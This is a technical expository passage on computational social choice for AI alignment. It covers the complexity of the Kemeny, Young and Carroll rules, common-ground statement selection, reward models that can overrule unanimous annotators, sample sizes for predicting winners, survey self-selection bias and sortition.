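Majorities of this size cannot form a three-way cycle, so they cannot form a longer one either. In a longer cycle, the head-to-head result between any two alternatives that are not neighbors closes a shorter cycle, whichever of them wins, and repeating this step eventually produces a three-way cycle. The majorities therefore fit into a single ranking that overrules none of them, and this is the only Kemeny ranking. A computer can find it by filling in the table and sorting the alternatives by their number of head-to-head wins. This takes about n × m² steps, even with 100 alternatives.

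With 100 voters, the problem is easy if at least 67 are guaranteed to agree on every pair of alternatives, but it remains NP-hard if the guarantee is only 66. To prove the hardness result, Madarasi starts from a hard three-voter profile. For 100 voters, the construction uses 32 copies of each ballot and adds two pairs of opposite ballots. The voters then split 66 to 34 on every pair of alternatives, and the best rankings stay the same.

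A profile can fall well short of the threshold and still be easy. In the original nine-voter profile, only five voters preferred Warn to Answer, yet there was no cycle. It is also hard for every pair to meet the threshold, especially when a language model produces several similar responses and people have no strong preference between them. But a few close contests have a limited effect. Bredereck cites a result that if k pairs lack a two-thirds majority, a Kemeny ranking overrules at most k of the two-thirds majorities on the other pairs.

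The amount of disagreement therefore matters as well as the number of alternatives. If all voters prefer x to y, every Kemeny ranking places x above y, so a computer can settle that pair in advance. Bredereck tested algorithms that search only over the pairs on which voters disagree. They did well when there were few such pairs, including cases where the subset method was slower. In the Formula One data, where 90 to 100 percent of driver pairs finished in different orders in different races, the algorithms often failed to finish within three hours.

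### Carroll's rule and Young's rule

Lewis Carroll's rule, also called Dodgson's rule, counts the swaps an alternative needs to become the Condorcet winner. Young's rule, another NP-hard method, instead counts the voters that must be removed. In the nine-voter cycle, Answer becomes the Condorcet winner after two removals, Decline after four and Warn after six. Answer therefore wins under Young's rule, as it did under Carroll's.

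The table of margins is not enough for either rule. Removing or changing one ballot can affect several contests at once, so the computer also needs a record of which preferences occur together on the same ballot. It can still group similar ballots and work with the totals. To score x under Young's rule, it needs only the set of rivals that each ballot places above x. With ten alternatives there are 2⁹ = 512 such sets, and the problem is to decide how many ballots of each kind to remove. Carroll's rule also depends on the order of those rivals, because x has to pass the nearest one first, so there are 986,410 kinds of ballot.

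Both calculations are integer programs, problems of finding the best whole numbers subject to constraints. The number of unknowns depends on m but not on n. Hendrik Lenstra proved in 1983 that integer programs with a fixed number of unknowns can be solved in polynomial time. So if the list of alternatives is fixed, extra voters only add digits to the numbers in the program. Adding alternatives matters more, especially for Carroll's rule, where the number of kinds of ballot grows faster than the number of subsets in the Kemeny method.

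Young's rule and Carroll's rule, unlike the Kemeny rule, are easy to compute when there are few voters. With three voters, Young's rule has only eight possible sets of voters to remove. Under Carroll's rule, with three voters and 100 alternatives, there are at most a million combinations of ballot positions to test for each alternative. These rules become hard only when there are many voters and many alternatives.

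### When the alternatives are all possible texts

An AI system that drafts a joint statement for a group has no fixed list of alternatives. It could write more paragraphs than any computer could store, so m has no practical limit. The subset method is useless here, and so is an ordinary Borda count, because nobody can rank every possible paragraph.

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine deals with this by holding votes on small samples of statements. It draws 16 statements from a language model, predicts how each participant would rank them, and keeps the winner under the Schulze rule, which elects the Condorcet winner when one exists. It produces four statements this way, and the participants rank them themselves. In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) ask whether 16 and four statements are enough to find common ground, and how to define "enough".

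Their standard is the proportional veto core, which the economist Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981. It gives every group power to block alternatives in proportion to its size. A group with 30 percent of the voters can block an alternative if all its members prefer the same other alternatives to it, and those make up more than 70 percent of the list. The core consists of the alternatives that no group can block.

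In the original nine-voter profile, five voters (56 percent) put Answer last. To block it, they must all prefer more than 44 percent of the alternatives to it. They all prefer the other two, which are 67 percent, so they can block it. The four voters (44 percent) who put Decline last need more than 56 percent, so they can block Decline for the same reason. No group of voters can block Warn. The core therefore excludes both the plurality winner and the STV winner.

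When there are infinitely many alternatives, a percentage of the list has no obvious meaning, so Chooi and colleagues use a probability instead. They treat a language model as a random source of statements and define the share of any set as the chance that the next statement belongs to it. They also add a small tolerance, ε. A group with a fraction t of the voters can block a statement only if all its members prefer every statement in some set to the blocked one, and that set has a share greater than 1 − t + ε. Without the tolerance, the core might be empty, because for every statement there could be another that everyone likes better. With the tolerance, a random statement always has at least an ε chance of being in the core.

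To find such a statement, the system draws a batch of statements, picks a voter at random, asks which statement that person likes least, and deletes it. It repeats this with another random voter each time until one statement is left. The number of questions grows roughly as 1/ε², with an extra logarithmic factor, and does not depend on the size of the population. For ε = 0.1 and 95 percent confidence, the formula in the proof gives 10,777 statements and 10,776 questions.

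The sample size needed does not depend on the population size, for much the same reason as in an opinion poll. For each statement outside the core, there is a group that can block it and a set of statements that group prefers to it. If the random sample contains both in nearly the right proportions, the same veto works within the sample. The sample has to be accurate about only one group and one set for each statement drawn, not about every possible group.

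Chooi and colleagues also prove that no other method can do much better in the worst case. If two statements split the population almost evenly, it takes about 1/ε² answers to learn which is ahead. Recognizing a good statement is therefore harder than generating one. For ε = 0.1, 30 random statements have at least a 95 percent chance of including one in the core, and the Habermas Machine's 16 would have at least an 81 percent chance if they were drawn from the same source, but identifying that statement can take far more answers than there are statements.

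These methods need very little computing, but they could require a lot of work from people. The first person asked would have to pick the worst of 10,777 statements. In another version, people compare only two statements at a time, but this takes about 58 million comparisons at the same settings. These figures come from a worst-case proof. In simulations, the procedure found good statements with small samples of voters and statements. A real consultation at the scale needed for the guarantee would probably have to rely on an AI model's predictions of people's answers, and the guarantee would not cover errors in those predictions.

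The choice of language model also affects which statements a group can block. Suppose a model writes neutral summaries 99 percent of the time and insults a minority the other 1 percent. If a slight majority prefers the insult, the Schulze rule can select it, however many neutral summaries are in the sample. Under the veto core, any group with more than 1 percent of the voters can block the insult if its members prefer the neutral summaries and the tolerance is small enough. But a group's veto is weaker when the model rarely writes statements the group would prefer. Chooi and colleagues say the source of statements must be broadly acceptable to the voters, and suggest using a model without the usual post-training or one built for the purpose.

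Researchers tested several methods on opinions that ChatGPT generated for imaginary people. The Schulze rule and plurality sometimes chose statements that sizable groups could block even with a generous tolerance. Language models asked to write a common-ground statement did well, but when the model was poorly matched to the population, its statements were significantly easier to block than the statements that survived random vetoes.

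## How far exact solvers and approximations get with hard rules

The subset method does the same amount of work on every profile with the same number of alternatives, so it becomes impractical at around 40 alternatives. Optimization software exploits agreement among voters, and on a laptop it can find exact Kemeny rankings of several hundred alternatives, usually within seconds. It still fails on a few profiles, and the approximations that could replace it do not guarantee the right winner.

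### The Kemeny rule as an integer program

To use this software, researchers turn the ranking into a list of yes-or-no variables. For each pair of alternatives, c(x, y) is 1 if the ranking puts x above y and 0 if it doesn't. As before, N(y, x) is the number of voters who prefer y to x. The task is then to

minimize the sum of c(x, y) × N(y, x) over all ordered pairs,

subject to c(x, y) + c(y, x) = 1 for every pair,

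and c(x, y) + c(y, z) + c(z, x) ≥ 1 for every three alternatives.

The last condition rules out cycles. In the nine-voter cycle, a solver that followed every majority would set c(Warn, Answer), c(Decline, Warn) and c(Answer, Decline) all to 0. Their sum has to be at least 1, so the solver must overrule one majority. Overruling the majority for Decline over Answer increases the objective least.

A solver usually begins by letting the variables take fractional values. This gives a linear program, which is much easier to solve. Every real ranking is still allowed, so the best fractional score is a lower bound on the score of any ranking. If the solution contains only zeros and ones, it is a Kemeny ranking and the solver stops. Otherwise the solver picks a fractional variable, tries it as 0 and as 1, and repeats the process in each branch. It abandons a branch when the lower bound there is no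 lower than the score of the best ranking found so far. This technique, called branch and bound, can still take exponential time on a hard profile.

The program is so large that setting it up can take longer than solving it. It has 323,400 conditions on triples for 100 alternatives and about 8.9 million for 300.

### Settling pairs in advance

*Efficient space reduction techniques by optimized majority rules* (Phung and Hamel, 2025) shrinks the program by working out the order of many pairs before the solver starts. The argument is easiest to follow in the nine-voter cycle, where the margins are 5 for Answer over Warn, 3 for Warn over Decline and 1 for Decline over Answer.

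Suppose a ranking puts Decline above Warn. If the two are neighbors, swapping them removes 3 disagreements. If Answer lies between them, moving Decline to the bottom removes 3 and adds 1. Both changes reduce disagreement, so every Kemeny ranking has Warn above Decline. The same reasoning puts Answer above Warn, so Answer is also above Decline, against the majority. This settles the whole ranking without any search.

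With more alternatives, many different groups could lie between y and x in a ranking that puts y first. There are two ways to repair such a ranking: move y down to just below x, or move x up to just above y. If a weighted average of the two savings is positive, at least one repair must be an improvement. Writing δ(x, y) for the majority margin of x over y, x must therefore come above y in every Kemeny ranking if, for some weight α between 0 and 1,

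δ(x, y) > sum over z of max(0, α·δ(y, z) + (1 − α)·δ(z, x)).

The sum runs over every z that could still lie between them, and leaves out terms that would only help. An earlier theorem by Robin Milosz and Hamel fixed α at one half. In the example, that version does not settle the order of Warn and Decline, because the right-hand side is (1 + 5) / 2 = 3, which equals the margin. Putting all the weight on the first repair lowers the right-hand side to 1.

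Each settled pair reduces the number of alternatives that could lie between other pairs, so the program repeats the test until it settles no more pairs. It then splits the list wherever every alternative above the cut must rank above every alternative below it. The solver can rank each of the resulting blocks separately.

### Results on real and artificial profiles

Phung and Hamel tested this on a MacBook Air, giving the solver one processor core and at most 300 seconds. They compared it with Gurobi, a leading commercial solver, running with its shortcuts on and a simpler way of cutting the list into blocks. Their method also used Gurobi, but with those shortcuts off.

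The real profiles came from PrefLib, a public library of preference data. More than 5,300 of them had at least 20 alternatives and could not be solved just by following the majorities. The new method exceeded the time limit on four of these. The table gives average total times, including preprocessing, for the profiles with the most disagreement. The last row covers profiles that the simpler method could not cut into blocks of 200 or fewer. The researchers did not run the comparison method on these because it often exceeded the time limit.

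| Alternatives | Profiles | With preprocessing | Gurobi comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–80 | 6 | 0.3 seconds | 4 seconds |
| 81–120 | 51 | 0.9 seconds | 10 seconds |
| 121–160 | 36 | 2.0 seconds | 27 seconds |
| 161–700 | 199 | 2.2 seconds | 41 seconds |
| 321–1,080 | 569 | 3.5 seconds | not run |

Most profiles in the last row are nearer the bottom of the range, with an average of about 356 alternatives. The profiles also have few voters, typically a few dozen or fewer, and every voter ranks every alternative, which few people could do with 300 policies. But extra voters barely affect the search, so these times are a fair guide to how long the search would take with more of them.

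To see what makes a profile hard, Phung and Hamel also generated artificial ones by giving each voter a noisy copy of a "true" ranking. When voters put neighboring alternatives in the right order about 53 percent of the time, preprocessing cut the solver's time by a factor of hundreds. At 50.5 percent, it cut the time by a factor of only 1.5 to 6. The solver failed to solve four of the 2,400 profiles, all with five voters and the highest noise level.

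Preprocessing can settle most of the pairs and still leave a block almost as large as the original problem. In a test with 500 alternatives, it settled 95 percent of the pairs at one noise level, but the largest block still had 498 alternatives on average.

Ali and Meila (2011) found a similar pattern in *Experiments with Kemeny Ranking*, which compared 104 algorithms and combinations of algorithms on search-engine results, ski races and artificial rankings. They sorted the problems into regimes of strong, weak and no consensus. Under strong consensus, a branch-and-bound search that builds the ranking from the top down examines only about m² partial rankings. In the regime they found most interesting, the best methods included the integer program and local search, which moves single alternatives to better positions until no move helps.

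When there is no consensus, the ballots look almost random and many rankings have nearly the same score. The exact answer then takes the most computation to find and is least informative about what the voters want. But an election still needs a winner, and rankings with nearly equal scores can put different candidates first.

### What an approximation guarantees

An approximation algorithm for the Kemeny rule guarantees that its ranking has at most some multiple of the smallest possible number of disagreements with the voters' ballots. Several fast methods guarantee a factor of two. That guarantee is little evidence of fairness, because letting one randomly chosen voter dictate the collective ranking achieves the same factor on average. This holds because the number of disagreements between two ballots can't exceed the sum of their disagreements with the Kemeny ranking.

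In 2007, Claire Kenyon-Mathieu and Warren Schudy proved a much stronger result, a polynomial-time approximation scheme. For any fixed ε above zero, it finds a ranking with at most 1 + ε times the minimum number of disagreements in polynomial time, though the time grows steeply as ε shrinks. This seems to make NP-hardness much less of an obstacle, since one can choose to get within 1 percent or 0.1 percent of the minimum.

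However, the guarantee covers a ranking's score, not which option it puts first. Suppose 501 voters prefer x to y and 500 prefer y to x. The ranking with x first has 500 disagreements and the ranking with y first has 501, so the wrong ranking is within 0.2 percent of the best score.

The error can also affect contests that aren't close. Suppose 1,000 voters rank 100 alternatives and all of them put x first. 600 voters rank the other 99 in one order, and 400 rank them in the reverse order. The Kemeny ranking puts x first and follows the 600, which produces 400 disagreements on each of 4,851 pairs, or 1,940,400 in all. Each place x moves down adds only 1,000 disagreements, so an algorithm with a 1 percent tolerance could put everybody's favorite in twentieth place. A sensible program would check for unanimous preferences separately, but the approximation guarantee alone doesn't require it.

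Even an exact solver may not determine the winner. Phung and Hamel give an example with four voters and eight alternatives, numbered 1 to 8. The minimum is 35 disagreements, and eight rankings achieve it. Alternative 2 comes first in six of them and alternative 3 in the other two, because the voters split two to two between them. A solver that stops at the first optimal ranking will report only one of these two winners. The faster version of Phung and Hamel's preprocessing looks for only one optimal ranking, and in this example it finds one with alternative 2 first. That is harmless when a researcher merges search results, but in an election the winner would depend on a shortcut in the software.

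Ties can also make a rule hard to compute. The Ranked Pairs rule goes through the majorities from largest to smallest and accepts each one unless it would complete a cycle. This is quick with a fixed order for breaking ties between equal majorities, but deciding whether a given alternative could win under some tie-breaking order is NP-complete (both NP-hard and in NP). Döring, Malanowski and Neubert (2026), in *Cost-Free Neutrality for the River Method*, study a close relative called River, which also rejects a majority if the losing alternative has already lost to another. They prove that this small change makes it possible to find every potential winner in polynomial time, and their algorithm also produces a certificate for each one. In the nine-voter cycle, Answer wins under both rules despite losing to Decline by 1, because Answer beats Warn by 5 and Warn beats Decline by 3, and both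 of those majorities are larger.

### Whether "approximately the winner" is good enough

An approximate ranking usually isn't good enough for a binding decision, because a losing side could later refute the official result by producing a better ranking. Organizers can run an exact solver with a published rule for ties, though it may not finish. They can also declare the output of a specified fast algorithm to be the result. That is legitimate, but the algorithm is then the voting rule, and people should judge it by its own properties rather than those of the Kemeny rule. Or they can pick a rule like River that needs no approximation.

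Small ranking errors matter less in AI training, because a developer aggregates judgments on a great many prompts, annotators make mistakes anyway, and swapping two nearly tied responses on one prompt does little harm. But errors that consistently go against the same group of people don't average out. The last stage of RLHF also magnifies small differences in score, so the harder a developer trains, the more a small ranking error matters.

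### How a reward model can overrule everyone

A reward model is also an approximation, with no bound on how far its ranking can be from the voters' ranking. If the developer can give each response any score, Bradley–Terry training reproduces the Borda ranking, which always places one response above another when every voter prefers it. But a real reward model computes its scores from features of the text. In the simplest version, the reward for a response y is a weighted sum of its features φ(y), with the same weights for all responses. This corresponds to training only the last layer of a neural network.

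*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that such a model can rank y above x even though every annotator prefers x to y. The result covers the Bradley–Terry loss and a broad family of other convex losses, so switching to another standard loss doesn't avoid the problem.

In a small constructed example, ten annotators compare four responses, which the model represents by their detail and humor relative to a typical response. Nine care mostly about detail, with weights of 10 for detail and 1 for humor. The tenth dislikes both, with weights of −1 and −2.

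| Response | Detail | Humor | Value to the nine | Value to the tenth | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v | 1 | 0 | 10 | −1 | 3.31 |
| w | 0 | 1 | 1 | −2 | 0.97 |
| x | 0.1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | −0.15 |
| y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All ten annotators prefer x to y. But the weights that minimize the Bradley–Terry loss over the six pairs, about 3.31 for detail and 0.97 for humor, rank y above x. According to the fitted model, only 46 percent of annotators prefer x to y.

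The nine value detail ten times as much as humor, but their labels don't show this, because their narrow preference for w over y counts exactly as much as their strong preference for v over y. The fit therefore gives humor too much weight, which lowers x relative to y because x has less humor. The unanimous comparison of x and y only weakly offsets this, because their features are similar. Any single annotator's weights would have ranked x above y, so linear scoring alone doesn't explain the error. The Borda rule would also have ranked x above y, with 12 points to 2.

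Halpern and colleagues point out that perfect unanimity is rare in practice, but they think the failure matters because it means ignoring the strongest signal of agreement people can give. They also note that later work by Hollender and Kraiczy extends the result to richer kinds of reward model. The theorem shows only that some set of responses and annotators produces the failure, so we can't infer from it that deployed reward models often fail this way.

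More computing power would not help here, because the training has already found the exact minimum of its loss. The remedy is to change the training objective, which can make the problem computationally demanding again. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) describes how Ge and colleagues adapted a combinatorial voting rule to linear rewards to obtain the missing guarantees. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm, based on linear programs, that violates fewer unanimous and majority preferences than linear Bradley–Terry training does. How to run it efficiently with many alternatives is still an open question.

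### Two claims that computation really does bind

Some researchers argue that aligning AI with many people is infeasible for reasons much deeper than the difficulty of one voting rule. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, imagines N agents, some human and some artificial, who exchange messages about M objectives. An objective might be how good the outcome of some task is. The agents succeed when, with high probability, every two of them have estimates of each objective that differ by at most ε. Nayebi's lower bound is that, in the worst case, they must exchange on the order of

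M × N² × log(1/ε) bits.

This counts communication, not computing time. In the abstract of the later version, Nayebi writes that "no amount of computational power or rationality" can avoid the overhead. The population appears in the formula as N² because the proof adds up the bits needed by every pair of agents.

That addition is a mistake if one message can serve several pairs. In the proof's example, each agent holds a private number and the objective is their sum, suitably scaled. One agent could collect everyone's rounded numbers, add them up and send everyone the total. For 1,000 agents this takes 1,998 messages, compared with 499,500 pairs. The messages need a few more digits as N grows, to keep the rounding errors small, but total communication still grows only a little faster than N. Elections use a central tally like this, but they require less than Nayebi does, because voters can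 go on disagreeing after the count.

Nayebi's most dramatic figures are upper bounds: a particular procedure is sure to finish within that time, but the problem may not require that long. For agents with limited computing power, the bound grows exponentially with N² × D, where D is the number of possible states of the task. For one human and one AI on a task with a single possible state, Nayebi calculates a bound more than 26 billion digits long. With only one possible state, the two have nothing to find out, so the figure mostly shows how loose the bound is.

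The size of D is a more serious concern, since the number of situations an AI could face grows exponentially with the length of its input. Nayebi (2026) argues in the published version of *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment* that limited samples will miss rare situations in which the system does great harm, and that oversight should focus on safety-critical cases. This would be a problem even for an AI with a single user.

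Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025), in *The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment*, make a claim specifically about RLHF. They call it a trilemma: no system can represent diverse human values accurately, withstand attacks and unusual conditions, and remain computationally feasible. For a global population, they say, achieving the first two takes a number of operations at least proportional to

2^d / (ε² × n × δ),

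where d is the number of dimensions needed to describe the context, n is the size of the population, ε is the allowed error in representing its values, and δ is the allowed chance of failing under attack or changed conditions. The exponential growth comes from d. Fifty yes-or-no features describe about a million billion different contexts, and a guarantee that treats each one as a separate problem has to deal with them all. The population is in the denominator, so, read literally, the formula makes the task easier as more people are added.

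Elsewhere in the paper, Sahoo and colleagues give a sample requirement that does rise with population. It equals the number of people times the number of possible attacks, divided by ε², so it grows in proportion to the population, although they call it exponential. Fewer samples are enough to meet their definition of representation. Under that definition, a system is representative if its estimate of the population's average valuation is within ε of the truth, and a random sample can estimate an average about as well for a large population as for a small one. That estimate can also be accurate while a minority is miserable, so the definition doesn't capture the diversity that the trilemma is supposed to be about.

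Robustness is harder to achieve because it requires finding the system that does best under the worst possible attack, and finding that attack is NP-hard in general. Sahoo and colleagues suggest defending against a limited list of plausible threats, and they acknowledge that their "complexity sketches" may overstate the computation required in particular settings. They also estimate that current RLHF systems use about a thousand samples and have representation errors of around 0.3, which they say leaves "vast room for improvement" before any theoretical limit applies.

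## How many people must be asked to get the right result

A random sample of about 13,700 ballots is enough to identify the Borda winner among ten alternatives with 99 percent confidence, if the winner is well ahead. The same number works for a city of a million people and for the whole world. But the ballots must come from people chosen at random, not from volunteers.

### Why the size of the population drops out

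In *Sample Complexity for Winner Prediction in Elections*, Bhattacharyya and Dey (2018) define the sample complexity of a voting rule as the smallest number of votes one must look at to name the winner with probability at least 1 − δ. They assume that the margin of victory is at least ε × n for n voters, and they assume nothing else about how people vote. The margin of victory is the smallest number of votes that would have to change to change the winner.

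Suppose there are two alternatives and 55 percent of voters prefer x to y. Changing 5 percent of the votes would produce a tie, so a ten-point lead corresponds to ε = 0.05. Now draw s votes at random. On average 55 percent of them favor x, and the sample names the wrong winner only if that share falls to 50 percent or less, which is an error of at least ε. A standard concentration bound limits how often a random average strays that far from its true value. The probability is at most

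2 × e^(−2 × s × ε²).

Setting this equal to δ and solving for s gives

s = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²),

where ln is the natural logarithm. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the answer is 1,060 votes. This is cautious, and a more exact calculation gives about 540.

The formula does not include the number of voters. A randomly drawn vote favors x with probability 0.55 whether there are ten thousand votes or ten billion, and the sampling error depends only on that probability and the number of draws. Cutting the risk of error from one in a hundred to one in a million takes only about 2,900 votes, but halving the margin quadruples the required sample. As in the search for common-ground statements, no cleverer method avoids this increase.

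### How the voting rule affects the sample

The argument for the Borda rule is similar. Scale the points so that first place is worth 1 and last place 0. Take a ballot that ranks the winner above some rival, and replace it with one that puts the rival first and the winner last. This closes the gap between them by at least one point. So if the margin of victory is at least ε × n, the winner's average score must lead every rival's by about ε or more. A sample that estimates all m average scores to within ε/3 therefore names the right winner. Putting ε/3 into the concentration bound and adding up the risks for the m alternatives gives

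s = 9 × ln(2m/δ) / (2ε²).

Dey's thesis, *Resolving the Complexity of Some Fundamental Problems in Computational Social Choice* (2017), gives the constants for other rules. The last column uses ten alternatives, a 5 percent margin and a 1 percent risk of error.

| Rule | Votes that are always enough | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 9 ln(2/δ) / (2ε²) | 9,500 |
| Borda | 9 ln(2m/δ) / (2ε²) | 13,700 |
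| STV | 3m² (m ln 2 + ln(2m/δ)) / ε² | 1.7 million |
| Copeland | 25 (ln(2m/δ))³ / (2ε²) | 2.2 million |

The number of alternatives hardly matters for Borda. With 1,000 alternatives instead of ten, 22,000 votes are enough. STV looks much worse because one wrong elimination can change everything that follows. The proof requires accurate counts for each of the 2^m sets of alternatives that might remain at some stage, which may be more than STV needs. The best lower bound in the thesis is about 95 votes at these settings, far below the number the proof shows to be enough.

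The margin also depends on the voting rule. In a large population with the same proportions as the original nine-voter profile, moving one vote in 18 from Answer to Decline would tie them under plurality. Under Borda, at least one vote in 12 would have to change before Warn lost its lead. With these margins, the formulas give about 7,700 votes for plurality and 4,100 for Borda, so Borda needs fewer ballots, though each must be fuller.

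Sampling voters mainly saves the time of the people who would otherwise have filled in ballots. It barely shortens the Kemeny rule's running time, which depends mostly on the number of alternatives. With ten alternatives, about 45,500 random votes are enough to estimate every head-to-head percentage to within one point with 99 percent confidence, according to the same concentration bound applied to all 45 pairs.

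### When the result is close

For the Borda rule with ten alternatives and a 1 percent risk of error, the sample grows quickly as the margin shrinks:

| Margin of victory | Votes to sample |
|---|---|
| 5 percent | 13,700 |
| 0.5 percent | 1.4 million |
| 0.1 percent | 34 million |

In a country with ten million voters, the last figure exceeds the number of ballots, so officials might as well count them all. A tighter proof would cut each figure by a little more than half, but the hundredfold jump from the first row to the second would remain. If a single ballot decides the election, any sample might miss it. Sampling can settle a clear result with very few ballots, but it cannot replace a full count when the result is close.

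Organizers usually don't know the margin in advance, but the thesis shows how to estimate it from a sample. For plurality, its formula gives about 6,400 votes to get within 10 percent of the electorate at 99 percent confidence. The thesis mentions 3,600 votes, which fits 90 percent confidence. Organizers can also keep drawing votes until the lead is too large to attribute to chance, much as auditors do when checking a completed count. Elections decided district by district are harder, and the method in *Sampling-Based Winner Prediction in District-Based Elections* (2022) handles an unknown margin only when there are two candidates.

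A near tie matters less if the aim is a good outcome rather than the exact winner. In *Can a Few Decide for Many?*, Caragiannis, Micha and Peters (2024) place people and alternatives at points in a space, where an alternative is worse for a person the farther away it is. A random panel picks the alternative with the smallest total distance to its members. With m alternatives and a panel on the order of ln(m/ε)/ε² people, the expected total distance to the whole population is at most 1 + ε times the minimum. This bound holds even in a near tie, because the panel is likely to confuse only alternatives that are almost equally good.

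Much smaller samples still give some guarantee. One random person's favorite has, on average, at most three times the minimum cost. *Random Dictators with a Random Referee* (Fain, 2018) describes a method in which two random people name their favorites and a third chooses between them. This method also limits the average of the squared cost ratio, so very bad outcomes must be rare. These guarantees depend on selecting people at random. If a small panel is fixed in advance, its choice can have nearly five times the minimum cost, because everyone outside the panel may want something else.

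Critics of decisions by lot have long pointed out that an unlucky draw can produce a terrible panel. *The Panel Complexity of Sortition* (Brustle, Fioravanti and colleagues, 2025) shows that the chance of a decision far from the best one falls exponentially as the panel grows. It also shows that dividing a budget among m projects requires a panel that grows roughly in proportion to m, while choosing one of m alternatives requires a panel that grows only with the logarithm of m.

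### Many issues at once

An AI system has to settle thousands of issues. *Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) models this by sampling people and issues together. Each observation is one random person's answer on one random issue, with important issues drawn more often. The system then chooses from the available policies, each of which is a complete set of answers. For a language model, the available policies are all the behaviors that training could produce.

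When every issue is a yes-or-no question, the natural method is to choose the policy that agrees with the most sampled answers. The danger is overfitting, since a large enough collection of policies will contain one that matches the sample by luck. Qiu measures this danger by the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension V, the largest number of issues on which the available policies include every combination of answers. If the policies differ only in how cautious they are, V is 1, because none of them refuses a mild request and grants a dangerous one. If a policy can treat each of 1,000 issues independently, V is 1,000. Qiu proves that for some constant c, a sample of

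s = (c/ε²) × V × (log V + log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))

answers is enough to estimate, with probability at least 1 − δ, how often the population agrees with each available policy, to within ε for all policies at once. The chosen policy is then at most 2ε worse than the best one, because its own estimate may be too high by ε and the best policy's too low by ε.

The bound again omits the population size and depends instead on the system's flexibility, V. Standard estimates of V for neural networks grow with the number of adjustable weights, so the theorem guarantees very little for a large language model with billions of them. In practice such networks often generalize far better than these bounds suggest, but the assurance then comes from testing them rather than from the theorem.

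The guarantee also concerns average agreement, so a policy that sides with a 51 percent majority on every issue gets the top score even if the same 49 percent lose every time. Qiu does not study how hard it is to find the best-fitting policy or whether people answer honestly. When issues have three or more possible outcomes and every combination of rankings is allowed, no method based on samples can meet versions of Arrow's requirements and also settle on a definite answer as the sample grows.

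### When people select themselves

In early 2021, several surveys asked American adults whether they had received a COVID-19 vaccine. In *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) compared the surveys with health officials' counts of doses given. By mid-May, a survey of Facebook users with 250,000 responses a week was 17 percentage points too high. A Census Bureau survey with 75,000 responses per round was 14 points too high. A carefully recruited panel of about 1,000 people was off by 4.2 points.

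To explain the errors, they use an exact formula by the statistician Xiao-Li Meng. For s responses from a population of n,

error = ρ × √((n − s)/s) × σ.

Here σ measures how much people's answers vary, which is at most 0.5 for a yes-or-no question, and ρ is the correlation between responding to the survey and answering yes. With about 260 million adults and 250,000 responses, the square root is about 32, so a correlation of only 0.01 can produce an error of about 16 percentage points. A random sample of ten people has a typical error of 0.5/√10, also about 16 points, so 250,000 responses with that slight bias carry about as much information as ten random ones.

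The formula again includes population size. Random selection makes ρ shrink in proportion to 1/√n, which cancels the n under the square root. When people select themselves, nothing makes ρ shrink, so the same slight bias causes a larger error in a larger population. For example, Anthropic's AI interviewer collected answers from 80,508 Claude users. If someone used those answers to estimate the views of the world's roughly six billion adults, a correlation ρ of just 0.001 would put a yes-or-no estimate off by about 14 points.

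Statisticians try to correct such samples by giving more weight to people from underrepresented groups. The Facebook survey did not do this for education or race. Even after its other adjustments, people with no more than a high school education made up 21 percent of the sample but 39 percent of the population, and Black and Asian adults made up about half their share of the population. But the Census survey adjusted for both education and race and was nearly as wrong. It could reach only the roughly 81 percent of households with an email address or cell phone number on file, and *Reasons for COVID-19 Non-Vaccination from 2021 to 2023* gives response rates of 6.4 and 7.4 percent for two of its rounds in the first half of 2021. Weighting cannot help if the few who respond differ from others of the same age, race and education.

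Other surveys had similar failures. In Germany, *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 surveys with the official vaccination rate and found that 29 were off by more than chance would explain. The median error was 9.8 percentage points. In India, *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) found that a survey with 25,000 responses a week was about as accurate as a random sample of two people, while a smaller, better designed survey was about as accurate as a random sample of nine.

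*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to Bradley and colleagues, objects that Meng's framework leaves out errors other than biased sampling, and that a survey may still be useful for following trends even if its estimates of levels are biased. The point about trends is a fair defense of the Facebook survey, whose designers meant it for comparisons, but it is less help to a developer who wants to know which of two policies most people prefer. The developer also has no official count of people's values to check a survey against, so ρ remains unknown.

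Even a perfectly random sample can give poor estimates for small groups. A sample of 1,000 people includes about ten members of a group that makes up 1 percent of the population, and an estimate based on ten people has a margin of error of about 31 percentage points. If a group makes up 0.1 percent of the population, the sample has a 37 percent chance of including none of its members. Organizers can recruit extra members of small groups and reduce their weight in the total, but they have to know beforehand which groups matter.

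### The people nobody asks

A sample leaves out nearly everyone. If a developer drew 13,700 American adults at random, each adult would have about a 1-in-19,000 chance of taking part. Many people believe that those who must live with a decision should have a say in it. People outside the sample have no say, even if there is proof that their votes would almost certainly not have changed the result. To accept that proof, they also have to trust whoever drew the sample.

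Defenders of sortition, the selection of decision-makers by lot, reply that everyone has the same chance of a place, as *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) explains. Average influence stays equal too. Instead of certainly casting one vote in 260 million, each person has a 1-in-19,000 chance of casting one in 13,700. The political scientist James Fishkin offers a different defense, which Brustle and colleagues adopt. He argues that an assembly's decision should approximate what the whole population would decide if everyone deliberated. A hundred people can spend several weekends studying a question, which a whole country can't do.

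A hundred people are also a small sample. By the two-alternative formula, they identify the majority side with 99 percent confidence only if at least about 66 percent of the population supports it. Organizers invite a large number of people at random, usually by mail, and choose the assembly from those who volunteer. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) presents an algorithm for making that choice. It meets demographic quotas and favors volunteers from groups that rarely volunteer, so that everyone's overall chance of a place is close to equal. It relies on estimates of how likely each person was to volunteer, and it cannot include people who never would.

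Ireland combined a lottery with a full vote. Its Citizens' Assembly of 2016–2018 brought together 100 randomly selected people, whose work on abortion led to a national referendum. Combining the two meets the objection for a single important question, but no electorate could vote on each of the thousands of choices that go into training an AI system.

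## What people's answers fail to reveal

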